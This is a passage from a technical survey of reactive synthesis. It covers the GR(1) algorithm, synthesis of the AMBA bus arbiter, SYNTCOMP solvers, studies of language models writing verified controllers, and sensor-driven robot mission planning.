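This works for every past formula because its truth depends only on the steps up to now, whereas the truth of F g depends on future steps.

For the assumption about locked bursts, Bloem and colleagues added a three-valued variable s. It is 1 from the start of such a burst for as long as the owner keeps requesting the bus, and 0 or 2 otherwise. The assumption then becomes GF(s = 0 ∨ s = 2). In GR(1), the engineer supplies small deterministic automata like the one s encodes, instead of leaving the translation to a tool. Combining many of them can still produce exponentially many positions.

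Some requirements stay out of reach. The winning condition is a single implication, so it cannot express several separate ones joined by "and", such as

(GF r1 → GF g1) ∧ (GF r2 → GF g2)

Conditions of this kind are named after the logician Robert Streett. This one requires that each client that keeps making requests gets infinitely many grants, even if it withdraws some of those requests. The fairness guarantee for the bus is weaker, because a master that occasionally drops its request for one step may never get the bus.

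How much this matters depends on the specifications people write. Firman, Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Performance heuristics for GR(1) synthesis and related algorithms*, say that the fragment covers most of a well-known catalogue of LTL patterns. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) reports a less favourable figure. Its program, which infers formulas from example runs, found a GR(1) formula for 38 of 60 LTL problems from the synthesis competition. The other 22 were exactly those whose original formulas contained patterns outside the fragment.

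### Three nested fixed points

The algorithm's basic operation is the controllable predecessor, Cpre. For a set S of positions, Cpre(S) contains every position from which the controller can answer each legal input with a legal output that makes the next position one in S.

The winning region is the result of applying this operation over and over, in three nested loops:

νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. (qⱼ ∩ Cpre(Z)) ∪ Cpre(Y) ∪ (¬pᵢ ∩ Cpre(X))

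Here qⱼ stands for the set of positions where qⱼ is true, and ¬pᵢ for the set where pᵢ is false. The symbol μ means that the set starts empty and grows until it stops changing, while ν means that it starts with all positions and shrinks until it stops changing. Both processes end because there are finitely many positions.

The innermost set, X, contains positions where pᵢ is false and from which the controller can either keep pᵢ false or move closer to its goal. If the play stays in X forever, pᵢ remains false, so an assumption fails and the controller wins.

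Y ensures progress toward the goal qⱼ. From each position in Y, the controller can always move to one added in an earlier round, unless it is waiting while an assumption fails. The number of rounds is finite, so it can make only finitely many such moves before reaching qⱼ.

Z ensures that the controller can reach every goal repeatedly. The position after qⱼ must be one from which the controller can reach the next goal, and so on around the list.

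The specification with one client and a sometimes unavailable resource is small enough to solve by hand. The controller may issue a grant only while the resource is available (a is true), and the only assumption is GF a. The only goal is GF ¬w, where w is again true while a request is unanswered.

In the first round, all positions where w is false enter Y, since they satisfy the goal. Because of X, so do the positions where the client is waiting and a is false. From there, if a stays false forever, the assumption fails, and as soon as a becomes true, the controller can give the grant. In the remaining positions, the client is waiting although the resource is available, because the controller failed to give the grant when it could. These positions enter Y in the second round. At the next step, either the controller can give the missed grant, or a is false and the play is back in a position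 from the first round. Y now contains every position, so Z never shrinks and the specification is realizable.

Without the assumption, X adds nothing. The environment can always raise r and keep a false, so Y contains only the positions where w is false, and the controller cannot guarantee staying in them. Z becomes empty at the next round, so the specification is unrealizable.

The algorithm stores the intermediate sets, and the controller follows them. Its only extra memory is a counter for the current goal. When it reaches goal j, it moves on to goal j + 1, and after the last goal it returns to the first. The synthesized bus arbiter therefore serves its masters in rotation, although the specification doesn't include any order.

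### What the bound counts

The algorithm needs O(mn|Σ|²) symbolic steps, where m and n are the numbers of recurrence assumptions and guarantees, Σ is the set of all positions, and a symbolic step is one computation of Cpre. Starting each of the three loops from sets computed in earlier rounds reduces the factor of |Σ|³ in a naive implementation to |Σ|².

The time this takes is polynomial only in the number of positions, though people often describe it as simply polynomial. With v Boolean variables, the game has 2ᵛ positions, so the time can be exponential in the number of variables. That is still one exponential less than LTL synthesis requires. *Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* places GR(1) synthesis in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in singly exponential time.

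The bus specification for ten masters has about 50 Boolean variables, by a rough count of its signals and memory variables. That gives about 10¹⁵ positions, and the square of that number is about 10³⁰. No computer could take that many steps, so in practice the loops must converge in far fewer.

A computer could not list 10¹⁵ positions one by one, so the tool represents sets of positions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that test one variable after another and share repeated parts. The BDD for the set of all positions where HREADY is true needs only one test, however many other variables there are.

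The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the variables. For the formula (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ … ∨ (a10 ∧ b10), a diagram that tests each pair together has 22 nodes, while one that tests all the a's before all the b's has 2,048. The bound on the number of symbolic steps doesn't reflect this difference, because each step counts the same whether the diagram is huge or tiny.

### Two readings of "if the assumptions hold"

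One can read a GR(1) specification as an ordinary implication, in which all the environment's conditions together imply all the controller's. Bloem and colleagues recommend a stricter reading. The controller must obey its own safety conditions for as long as the environment has obeyed the environment's:

G((H ρe) → ρs)

Here ρe and ρs are the safety conditions of the environment and of the controller ("system"), and H means "at every step so far". Only the recurrence conditions are still related by a plain implication.

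Their first example has one input x and one output y. The specification assumes that x stays true from the second step on and that x and y are equal infinitely often. It requires the controller to keep y equal to x from the second step on and to make y false infinitely often. No controller can do both if the environment meets the assumptions. Under the ordinary reading, however, a controller can realize the specification by always setting y to the opposite of x. This violates the controller's own safety condition, but it also prevents x and y from ever being equal, so an assumption fails and the implication is true. Under the strict reading, this strategy fails and the specification is unrealizable, so the engineer learns that something is wrong with it.

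In a second example, the environment and the controller must each keep increasing a number, but the environment's number cannot exceed 10 and the controller's cannot exceed 5, so both eventually fail. The controller fails first, which violates the specification under the strict reading, but it still satisfies the ordinary reading because the environment fails later.

Any controller that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the ordinary one, and the algorithm above solves the strict one directly. *Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* points out that papers differ on which reading they call GR(1). Even under the strict reading, a controller may use legal moves to make a recurrence assumption fail, and it may behave arbitrarily once an assumption has failed.

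### Hours of computation and a very large circuit

Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. The standard allows 16. Finding the winning region, which is enough to know that an arbiter exists, took only a small part of this time. Most of the time was spent constructing the strategy, mainly on reordering the variables of the BDDs to keep them small. Synthesis for 10 masters took less time than for 9, and Bloem and colleagues say they don't know why.

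Circuit size was a bigger problem than running time. With one master, the synthesized circuit is about as large as a handwritten one. With ten, it is about a hundred times larger, while the handwritten circuit hardly grows with the number of masters. An engineer can have the masters take turns, which works for any number of them. The tool instead starts from a BDD that describes every allowed response in every position. It then derives a formula for each output, one at a time, using the freedom left by the specification to simplify the formula where possible. It does not look for the regularity that keeps the handwritten arbiter small.

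Bloem and colleagues connected the synthesized arbiter to handwritten masters and slaves, and it worked without problems. They concede that the circuit is hard to modify by hand, so an engineer who wants a change has to edit the specification and run the synthesis again.

### Writing down what the standard means

The specification was hard to write because ARM's document leaves many aspects of the arbiter open. Bloem and colleagues report long discussions about how a manufacturer might read the document and which behaviour the arbiter should therefore allow. For instance, the document does not require fairness, so an arbiter that always prefers the master with the lowest number would comply.

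Bloem and colleagues justify the assumption about locked bursts by saying that the standard forbids a master to hold on to its request. Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann (2016), in *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*, found no explicit rule of this kind and assumed only that the master eventually gives up its request for the lock. A proof that the arbiter meets its specification does not show which of the two assumptions real masters will satisfy.

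The specification also needed signals that the standard doesn't contain. START marks the beginning of an access, DECIDE marks when the arbiter chooses the next master, and LOCKED stores whether that master's access will be locked. Anyone writing the arbiter by hand faces the same ambiguities and needs much the same signals, so this part of the effort isn't specific to synthesis.

In return, the specification is short and easier to change than a program in a hardware language. When Bloem and colleagues sent a preliminary version to ARM's helpdesk, the staff quickly found errors in it. They take this as anecdotal evidence that people without training in formal methods can read such formulas. The errors also show that someone needs to check them. Bloem and colleagues found that mistakes showed up at once, as an unrealizable specification or an arbiter that behaved nonsensically, but that tracing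 the cause was difficult. Still, they doubt they would have reached a complete and consistent specification without the tool.

### The same bus, specified differently

Synthesis time depends strongly on how the specification is worded. Bloem and colleagues noticed this with the expression HBUSREQ[HMASTER], the request of whichever master owns the bus. They could write a separate formula for each master or add one variable that always copies the owner's request. Adding the variable let the tool handle considerably larger problems.

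Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, rewrote the whole specification. They added a signal from the standard that describes the type of the current transfer, which made START and LOCKED unnecessary, and increased the assumptions from four to nine. They then ran their specification and an earlier version through the same tool on the same computer.

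| Masters | Earlier version: time (s) | Godhal and colleagues: time (s) | Earlier version: gates | Godhal and colleagues: gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 982 | 182 |
| 5 | 203 | 53 | 9,033 | 920 |
| 10 | 18,789 | 630 | 45,912 | 2,825 |
| 16 | no result | 3,630 | no result | 6,056 |

With ten masters, synthesis is 30 times faster than with the earlier version, and the circuit has a sixteenth of the gates. The earlier version took over five hours for ten masters in this experiment, so it is slower than the version that took Bloem and colleagues an hour and a half. Synthesis for 16 masters takes about an hour. Part of the gain comes from changing the problem, since every added assumption rules out inputs the arbiter would otherwise have to handle. Godhal and colleagues took these assumptions from the protocol's rules, such as the rule that a master holds its control signals steady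 while the slave is not ready. The circuit still grows by a factor of 33 from 2 to 16 masters.

Filippidis and colleagues got further than earlier work and found what had limited it. They replaced the masters' separate lock-request inputs with two bits and encoded the current and next owners of the bus as numbers. This made synthesis about a hundred times faster, but the strategies still became too large. They then merged the fairness guarantees for the individual masters into one automaton that checks the masters in turn. Synthesis for 16 masters then took around five minutes and less than a gigabyte of memory, and they could go up to 33 masters, twice what the standard allows.

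To see why merging helped, they measured eight combinations of specification and settings, and traced the difference to a setting in the synthesis tool, Slugs. Slugs computes a strategy for each goal and then combines the strategies, but it had stopped reordering the BDD variables before the combination began. A variable order that suits each strategy separately can be very bad for all of them together. When reordering stayed on to the end, synthesis was also fast for the revised specification with separate fairness guarantees. So the exponential growth that earlier work had reported for this bus came at least partly from the software, and neither the fragment nor the protocol made it inevitable.

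Later work has mostly made the general algorithm faster. Firman and colleagues tested a list of shortcuts on 267 specifications, including versions of the bus arbiter. Most took less than five seconds even without the shortcuts. Among the 48 that took longer, faster ways of computing Cpre and handling BDDs cut the time by at least 60 percent in half of the cases. Their tool, Spectra, outperformed Slugs and an older tool on most versions of the ARM arbiter and the IBM buffer, by a margin that grew with the size of the specification. In *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking and Related Analyses*, Yatskan, Shevrin and Maoz (2025) sped up Spectra's realizability check by a further factor of at least two on average, partly by choosing better initial variable orders and discarding intermediate results that many analyses never use.

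Engineers usually change a specification many times, and each change requires a new check. In *Evolution-Aware Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking*, Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert therefore reuse results from one version when they check the next. They still list long running times as a significant barrier to using synthesis outside universities.

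## The competition's 1,586 specifications: solvers and language models

Several research groups spent years on the bus arbiter, so its running times are a poor guide to those for a specification that nobody has tuned. SYNTCOMP, the field's annual competition, provides better evidence because it runs every tool on the same large collection of specifications. Some of these fall outside GR(1), and the tools have to accept any LTL formula.

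### Rules and benchmarks

The competition started in 2014 and has had a track for LTL since 2016. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2024) describe the rules in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*. In the realizability part of the track, a tool only has to decide whether a controller exists. In the synthesis part, it must also output the controller as a circuit if one exists. A tool that gives a wrong answer faces disqualification. The organizers run a model checker on every circuit and assume that a circuit is correct if it is too large to check, which the paper reports had happened only a handful of times.

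One ranking counts the specifications a tool solves, with an hour allowed for each. A second scores the size of the tool's circuits. A circuit earns 2 points if it is the same size as the reference solution, more than 2 if it is smaller, and 1 if it is ten times as large.

The specifications come from participants' research, the literature and generators. Many belong to families with a parameter, such as an arbiter for n clients. Others describe multiplexers, parts of video games that run on programmable chips, or a game of tic-tac-toe that never ends. In 2021, the median formula was 896 characters long and had four inputs and three outputs, while the longest had 330,512 characters.

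When more than one tool easily solves every specification in a family, the organizers generate larger ones for that family. The collection therefore grew from 286 specifications in 2018 to 942 in 2021, and the percentage solved by the winner (93 percent in 2018, 90 percent in 2021) doesn't measure progress.

By 2025 the competition had 1,586 specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification, according to *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026). The winner, ltlsynt, which comes with Spot, solved 1,297, and SemML solved 1,295. Their order means little, because new benchmarks had triggered a crash in SemML that its developers, Křetínský and colleagues, call trivial to fix. The organizers present the rankings at the SYNT workshop, whose programme lists the 2026 results for 25 July (SYNT, 2026).

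### How far the worst case matters

For their paper on SemML 2.0, Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on the 2025 collection, which they count as 1,585 specifications, allowing half an hour for each. All four tools solved 924 of them in under ten seconds, and 128 remained unsolved by any tool.

So the doubly exponential bound is a poor guide to a typical specification. With all constants set to one, the bound for a formula of 896 characters is a number of states with about 10²⁶⁹ digits, yet most specifications in the collection take seconds to solve.

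Within a family, though, exponential growth is easy to see. As Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *SemML*, adding one to the parameter often more than doubles the number of states. Even if the running time just doubled with each additional client, a tool ten times as fast as its rival could handle only three more clients in the same time. Many families therefore have a lot of easy specifications, very few that only some tools can solve, and many more that no tool can solve. This is why people in the field regard solving a few dozen more specifications as a large improvement.

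### What made the solvers faster

The best LTL tool of 2017 used bounded synthesis. Strix entered in 2018 and won every year until it stopped competing in 2023. Strix labels states with formulas and builds the automaton piece by piece, as the later tool SemML also does.

An example from the 2025 SemML paper shows what the labels are good for. Suppose the controller sets both a and b, and the specification is

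¬a ∨ GF(a ∧ X b)

The first state's label contains this whole formula. If the controller sets a to false, the specification is satisfied. If it sets a to true, the label becomes GF(a ∧ X b), an obligation that never goes away, plus a record that b is due at the next step. Safra's construction produces states without such labels, so a solver has no basis for choosing between the two moves until it has explored the states that follow.

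Strix gives each label a score called trueness. In the basic version, it treats each temporal subformula as an independent true-or-false variable and computes the share of combinations that make the label true. The label above has two parts, and three of the four combinations satisfy it, so its score is 75 percent. Setting *a* to false raises the score to 100 percent, and setting it to true lowers the score to 50. Strix puts all unexplored states in one queue, explores those with extreme scores first, and periodically checks whether the part of the game it has built is enough to determine the winner.

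This approach has two weaknesses. Trueness does not account for time, so X X φ gets the same score whether φ is easy or impossible to satisfy. And because the queue is global, Strix can keep exploring other states when exploring one more successor of an important state would decide the game.

SemML explores more selectively. It follows only the move that looks best at each of the controller's turns, but every possible move at the environment's turns, until it has processed every state it reaches. Then it solves this partial game, counting every unexplored state as lost for the controller. If the controller wins, it also wins the full game, because its strategy never enters an unexplored state. Otherwise, SemML returns to some earlier choices and tries the next best move. It also runs the same search from the environment's side to detect unrealizable specifications.

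To train the model that ranks the moves, Křetínský and colleagues used 1,000 formulas assembled at random from typical assumptions and guarantees, keeping only those whose automata had at most 500 states. In games of this size, they could estimate how quickly each move leads to a win or a loss, and the model learned to compare pairs of moves. The model had to be simple because SemML needs hundreds of recommendations per second, so they chose sets of small decision trees that use three to ten features of each move.

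On the 2024 collection, SemML solved 49 specifications that Strix did not, but missed 27 that Strix solved. On 200 large formulas of the kind SemML was trained on, it solved 83 and Strix solved 30. These results suggest that the guidance works best on formulas that resemble its training data. On the competition's specifications, a significant part of the gain came from changes that involve no learning. For example, merging equivalent states made some games up to a hundred times smaller.

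Good guidance can't help much with an arbiter, because the controller needs an answer in nearly every state and the tool has to build all those states. It helps more with a common type of unrealizable benchmark, made by adding a contradiction deep inside a realizable specification, because the environment only has to reach that contradiction.

The table shows results for version 2.0, which appeared in April 2026, and for the older tools, all run on the same computer. "Circuit score" is the average over the circuits each tool produced.

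| Tool | Realizability | Mealy machines | Circuits | Circuit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

Strix, which no longer competes, still produced more circuits than either of the two leading tools of 2025. Converted from a logarithmic scale, the scores show that SemML 2.0's circuits are on average about 1.5 times as large as the smallest found by any of the four tools, compared with 1.4 times for Strix and 5 times for ltlsynt. SemML 2.0 was also at least 2.5 times as fast as each of the other tools on the harder specifications.

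### GPT-5 with one attempt

All these tools search a game. A language model can instead write a controller directly, and a model checker can then check whether it is correct. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) tested how well this works without further help in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*. They used the 433 specifications labelled "realizable" in the 2025 collection and left out the unrealizable ones to avoid confusing the language models.

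ltlsynt produced solutions for 396 of these specifications, each within ten minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt per specification, at a medium reasoning setting, with at most 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. It had to write the controller in either AIGER or SMV. AIGER, the competition's own format, lists a circuit's gates and wires by number. SMV, the input language of the model checker nuXmv, describes a state machine with named variables.

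| Outcome of GPT-5's attempt | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 229 | 150 |
| Ran out of tokens | 72 | 90 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Violated the specification | 40 | 48 |
| Model checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

In its better format, GPT-5 solved 53 percent of the specifications, and ltlsynt solved 91 percent. When ltlsynt succeeded, it took 4.6 seconds on average, while GPT-5 took 107. But GPT-5 solved a few specifications that ltlsynt could not.

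Egolf and colleagues also ran Qwen, a much smaller open model, repeatedly on the same prompt until it succeeded or ten minutes had passed. It solved 50 specifications in SMV, one of them on the 135th try. Because Qwen received no feedback on its errors, it often repeated the same incorrect controller.

### Verilog, a violating run, and a repair

Two months later, Schmitt and colleagues reported much better results with newer models, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used all 1,586 specifications and removed names and comments that might have revealed the solution. The language model has to decide whether a specification is realizable. If its answer is yes, it writes a controller in Verilog, a standard hardware design language. Otherwise it writes a counterstrategy, also in Verilog.

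A model checker then tests the module for up to ten minutes. If the module is wrong, the language model gets the violating run and a request to repair the module.

| Specifications solved | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

Gemini needed a repair to overtake ltlsynt's 1,297, but GPT-5.5 was ahead from the start. After two repairs, its lead was 170.

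One of their examples suggests how a language model can succeed where a search fails. A completion detector watches 27 clients and raises an output once all of them have reported since it last did so. Its controller has to remember which clients have reported. A machine with explicitly listed states needs one for each incomplete set of clients, or 2²⁷ − 1 states (about 134 million). The Verilog module stores the set in a 27-bit register. At each step it adds the new reports, and when all the bits are 1 it raises the output and clears the register. This takes fewer than twenty lines, and the module for 100 clients would be no longer. The specification is just as compact, because the competition's input format allows expressions such as "for every i from 0 to 26". Schmitt and colleagues gave the language model this compact form, whereas the solvers first expand it into one long LTL formula.

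The lead of 170 is over the 2025 competition results. SemML 2.0 came out a month before the GPT-5.5 paper, and the gap to its results is smaller. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications on its first attempt, about level with SemML 2.0's 1,391 Mealy machines and behind its 1,412 answers on realizability. With two repairs, GPT-5.5 was ahead by 55 to 92, depending on which SemML 2.0 result is used. The two experiments used different computers and time limits, so small differences mean little. Still, all four solvers in the SemML 2.0 experiment together solved 1,457 specifications, so GPT-5.5 must have solved at least nine that none of them did.

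### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-5 solved 53 percent of its specifications in March, and GPT-5.5 solved 88 percent at its first attempt in May. Schmitt and colleagues attribute the difference to a larger reasoning budget, feedback from the model checker, Verilog as the output language, and the inclusion of unrealizable specifications.

Feedback can't be the main reason, because the 88 percent was measured before any feedback. The repairs added 75 specifications to GPT-5.5's total and 162 to Gemini's.

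Reasoning improves results a great deal, up to a point. GPT-5.5 solved 123 specifications without reasoning, and 911, 1,287, 1,378 and 1,392 at its low, medium, high and highest settings. The medium setting solved 81 percent with about 3,450 reasoning tokens per specification, whereas GPT-5 averaged 8,930 tokens per answer when it wrote SMV. The token budget alone therefore doesn't explain the gap either, although the cap did stop GPT-5 in 72 cases.

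The output format probably accounts for more. In the experiment by Egolf and colleagues, switching from AIGER to SMV raised the number of correct answers by half, mostly by reducing syntax errors. Language models have presumably seen far more Verilog than AIGER or SMV, but neither study compared Verilog with them.

Unrealizable specifications make up 752 of GPT-5.5's 1,392 first-attempt solutions, and many unrealizable families in the collection differ little from one another. Schmitt and colleagues say their method handles realizable and unrealizable specifications equally well.

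They do not mention a fifth difference, the language model. They did not run GPT-5 in their own setup, so nobody can tell from the two papers how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from a better model.

The comparison by Schmitt and colleagues misleadingly lists GPT-5's result as 229 out of 1,586, or 14 percent, and their short version for the SYNT workshop repeats the figure. Egolf and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 433 specifications, so it failed on 204 and was not tested on the other 1,153.

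### Designs for any number of clients

The solvers build a controller for a fixed number of clients and have to start again when the number changes. An engineer would rather have one design that works for any number. Parameterized synthesis is the problem of finding such a design or showing that none exists. It is undecidable for LTL, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every specification. Some specifications, such as the completion detector's, still have designs that are easy to find.

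Schmitt and colleagues derived 57 specifications with an open parameter from the competition's families and asked language models for Verilog modules with the same parameter. GPT-5.5 solved about 36 on average. Feedback did not improve that result, but it raised Gemini's from 35 to 38. With the parameter fixed at the largest value in the competition, GPT-5.5 solved 41, Gemini 38, and ltlsynt and SemML 19 each. Leaving the parameter open therefore made the task only slightly harder for the language models.

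But "solved" has a weaker meaning when the parameter is open. Checking a design for every number of clients is also undecidable, so Schmitt and colleagues checked individual numbers, up to the largest in the competition. A successful check proves the design correct only for that number. For example, a module that counted clients with a five-bit counter could pass for every number up to 31 and fail at 32.

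### Starting from plain English

For the same 57 families, with the parameter again at its largest value, Schmitt and colleagues gave Gemini descriptions in English. Gemini either wrote the Verilog module directly or first translated the description into a formal specification and worked from that. The model checker then compared the modules with the original formal specification, which Gemini had not seen. On average over three runs, about 32 modules were correct when Gemini wrote them directly and 30 when it translated the description first. Gemini had solved 38 when it started from the original formal specification.

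The translations were less reliable. Of the 57, about 13 still had syntax errors after three attempts. Nine were provably equivalent to the original, nine were provably different, and the comparison ran out of time for the remaining 26. A different formula can still be a valid translation, because an English description can have several reasonable readings.

An engineer who has only the English text has no original formula to check a module against, only the translation. About 34 modules passed the check against the translation, but only about 26 of them also passed against the original. For the other 8 or so, the engineer would have had proof that the module matched the translation, but no confirmation that it did what the description asked for. The translation is still useful because a person can read and correct it before building anything.

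### Correctness from a check afterwards

If the model checker finishes and finds no error, a controller written by a language model is as trustworthy as one from a solver, because both come with a proof that every run satisfies the formula.

A machine written in SMV can get stuck after a few steps. It then has no infinite runs, so every formula about its infinite runs is true, and the machine would wrongly pass the check. Egolf and colleagues used a model-checker option that rejects such machines. They also verified that each machine's inputs fully determined its behaviour.

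The two approaches differ most when the checker runs out of time. In the same study, this happened with 42 of ltlsynt's 396 solutions and 41 of GPT-5's circuits. Egolf and colleagues counted ltlsynt's 42 as solved, because its algorithm guarantees a correct result, and GPT-5's 41 as unsolved. This is reasonable, since an unchecked circuit from a language model carries no guarantee. It also doesn't affect their conclusion, because even if all 41 had been correct, GPT-5 would have had 270 solutions, still fewer than ltlsynt's 396.

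Schmitt and colleagues likewise report that the checker timed out on a significant fraction of their unsolved cases, and they call their totals a lower bound on what the language models can do. The lower bound is the relevant number for an engineer who needs a proved controller. Checking a controller is far easier in theory than synthesizing one, but checking has become the bottleneck when language models write the controllers. Schmitt and colleagues made it more manageable by checking each guarantee separately.

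A language model's failure is also less informative than a solver's. A solver always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. If a language model finds neither a correct controller nor a correct counterstrategy, nothing follows about the specification, and another attempt may succeed. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, and the companies that sell the models can change or withdraw them.

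Running time still favours the solvers on easy specifications. There is little reason to use GPT-5.5 for the 924 specifications that every solver finishes in under ten seconds. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 took about four minutes on one difficult specification.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A total over the whole collection weights every specification equally, so one large family can decide a comparison. Křetínský and colleagues warn that a heuristic's fit to a single family, or to a single type of planted contradiction, can dominate the result. They recommend caution with such totals even though their own tool does well on them.

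The collection is also public, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google can say whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini were trained on it. Křetínský and colleagues kept it out of SemML's training data to avoid an unfair advantage. Removing names and comments makes a specification harder to recognize, but its formulas stay the same. The results for open parameters are some evidence that the models did not rely only on memorization, since the competition asks only for controllers with fixed numbers of clients.

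Schmitt and colleagues compare how many specifications each method solves but not the size of its circuits, which the competition also scores. Size was the more serious problem for the bus arbiter, and compact Verilog source doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

Finally, every benchmark is a finished formula, so the competition doesn't measure the work of deciding what an ambiguous document means, which was much of the work for the ARM bus. The experiment with English descriptions comes closer to measuring this, but Schmitt and colleagues wrote the descriptions for specifications that already existed.

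## A search robot: joining sensors and motion to a finite game

A bus arbiter reads and writes bits that change once per clock step, but a robot moves through continuous space and its camera delivers images, so the robot's task has to be translated before it can be solved as a game. *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) describes such tasks in GR(1) and turns the synthesized strategies back into motion. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) adds actions other than movement and allows the robot to react to its sensors sooner.

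In the later paper's main example, a robot looks for "Nemo" in four of the twelve regions of a floor. When its sensor detects him, it stays where it is and turns on its camera. If he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search, forever if necessary. A fixed sequence of moves can't do this, because the right move depends on what the sensor detects along the way.

### Three rooms as a game

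The engineer first divides the floor into regions that are convex polygons. Each region i gets a proposition ri, which is true while the robot is in it. The controller's outputs are these propositions and one for each action, such as "camera on". Its inputs are the sensor readings, reduced to true or false. For a camera, an image classifier has to decide whether the target is in view.

Take three rooms in a row, where rooms 1 and 3 each have a door only to room 2. The robot has to search rooms 1 and 3, and s is true when the sensor reports the target. Adapted to this floor, the formulas of Kress-Gazit and colleagues are:

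| Kind | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | At first the sensor reports nothing. | ¬s |
| Assumption | In room 2 the reading doesn't change. | G(r2 → (X s ↔ s)) |
| Guarantee | The robot starts in room 2. | r2 |
| Guarantee | It moves only through doors. | G(r1 → X(r1 ∨ r2)) ∧ G(r2 → X(r1 ∨ r2 ∨ r3)) ∧ G(r3 → X(r2 ∨ r3)) |
| Guarantee | It is in exactly one room. | G((r1 ∨ r2 ∨ r3) ∧ ¬(r1 ∧ r2) ∧ ¬(r1 ∧ r3) ∧ ¬(r2 ∧ r3)) |
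| Guarantee | It stays put while the sensor reports the target. | G(X s → ((X r1 ↔ r1) ∧ (X r2 ↔ r2) ∧ (X r3 ↔ r3))) |
| Guarantee | It keeps searching both rooms unless the sensor reports the target. | GF(r1 ∨ s) ∧ GF(r3 ∨ s) |

A program can use the floor plan to generate the formulas about doors and about being in exactly one room. At each step the robot senses before it moves, so the guarantee about staying put refers to X s, the new reading.

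Four states are enough for a controller:

| State | No report | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | go to room 2, then 3 | stay |
| Room 2, on the way to 3 | go to room 3 | impossible by assumption |
| Room 3 | go to room 2, then 1 | stay |
| Room 2, on the way to 1 | go to room 1 | impossible by assumption |

Room 2 needs two states because the reading there is always the same, so the controller has to remember which room it searched last.

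Without the "∨ s" in the last guarantee, the specification would be unrealizable, because the environment could keep the target in room 1 forever and the robot would have to stay there, never searching room 3. But the addition also allows the robot to meet both search requirements without ever visiting room 3. If the target keeps appearing and disappearing in room 1, s is true infinitely often, which satisfies both requirements. For example, a controller that waits ten steps after each disappearance before moving on would be correct, but a target that reappears every nine steps would keep it in room 1 forever.

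The assumption about room 2, by contrast, isn't needed for realizability. If the sensor could report the target there too, the robot could stay in room 2 until the report ended. The assumption correctly describes where the target can be seen, but it leaves the controller with no move for a report in room 2.

### From moves to a path

"Go to room 3" is only a symbol, so each move also needs a continuous controller, a rule that sets the robot's velocity according to its position. Kress-Gazit and colleagues model the robot as a point that can move in any direction and use a method by Conner, Rizzi and Choset. The method gives every point in the region a height, low at the exit and high along the other walls. The heights in between come from solving Laplace's equation, whose solutions have no local minimum in the interior, so a robot that always moves downhill can't get stuck before it reaches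 the exit. The method solves the equation on a disc, where an exact formula exists, and maps the solution back to the polygonal region.

The discrete proof covers every sequence of regions that the strategy can produce. It applies to the physical path if the robot passes through the same regions in the same order, which requires three things of each continuous controller:

- It works from any starting point in the region, because the robot enters wherever the previous controller left it.
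- It enters no third region on the way, since that region might be one the robot must avoid.
- It reaches the next region in finite time. Otherwise the robot could be on its way to room 3 forever, violating GF(r3 ∨ s).

Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), in *Synthesis for Robots*, point out that a robot may be unable to move from one region to another even if they share a border. A car, for instance, can't drive sideways. The list of possible moves therefore has to take into account the robot's dynamics as well as the map. DeCastro and Kress-Gazit (2015), in *Synthesis of nonlinear continuous controllers for verifiably correct high-level, reactive behaviors*, started from the discrete strategy the robot has to follow and designed continuous controllers for robots with more complicated dynamics. Other systems call a sampling-based motion planner for each move. This gives a weaker guarantee,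 because the planner may fail to find a path that the strategy relies on.

In 2007 the robot used its sensors only when it entered a region, but in the 2009 version it senses continually and can change its destination halfway across. The discrete state still changes only when the robot is in the region that the next state requires. A step therefore has no fixed length, and X means "by the time the next move is complete". When Nemo disappears, the camera may stay on until the robot has reached the neighbouring region, although the formula requires it to be off at the next step. If a sensor reading changes faster than the robot can cross a region, and each value sends the robot to a different exit, the robot could turn back and forth without reaching either.

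The guarantee also depends on a correct map and correct sensors. If the sensor reports Nemo where the assumptions rule him out, or if someone picks up the robot and puts it down elsewhere, the strategy most likely has no next move and the robot halts. (Later work looks for ways to recover from such events.)

### Sizes and times

The 2007 paper reports three syntheses on a floor with ten regions:

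| Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A nursery robot checks on babies and, if one cries, looks for an adult | 41 | 2 s |
| A drone searches four regions for injured people and may skip any where the ambulance is | 129 | 11 s |
| The ambulance drives to the people the drones have found | 282 | 60 s |

Some assumptions in these examples are there to reduce computation. For the ambulance, Kress-Gazit and colleagues assumed that a call for help ends as soon as the ambulance arrives, which made the automaton smaller. Two years later, computing a strategy with a few hundred states took a few seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, and computing one with 50,000 took about an hour. The program listed the states one by one instead of using decision diagrams like those for the bus arbiter.

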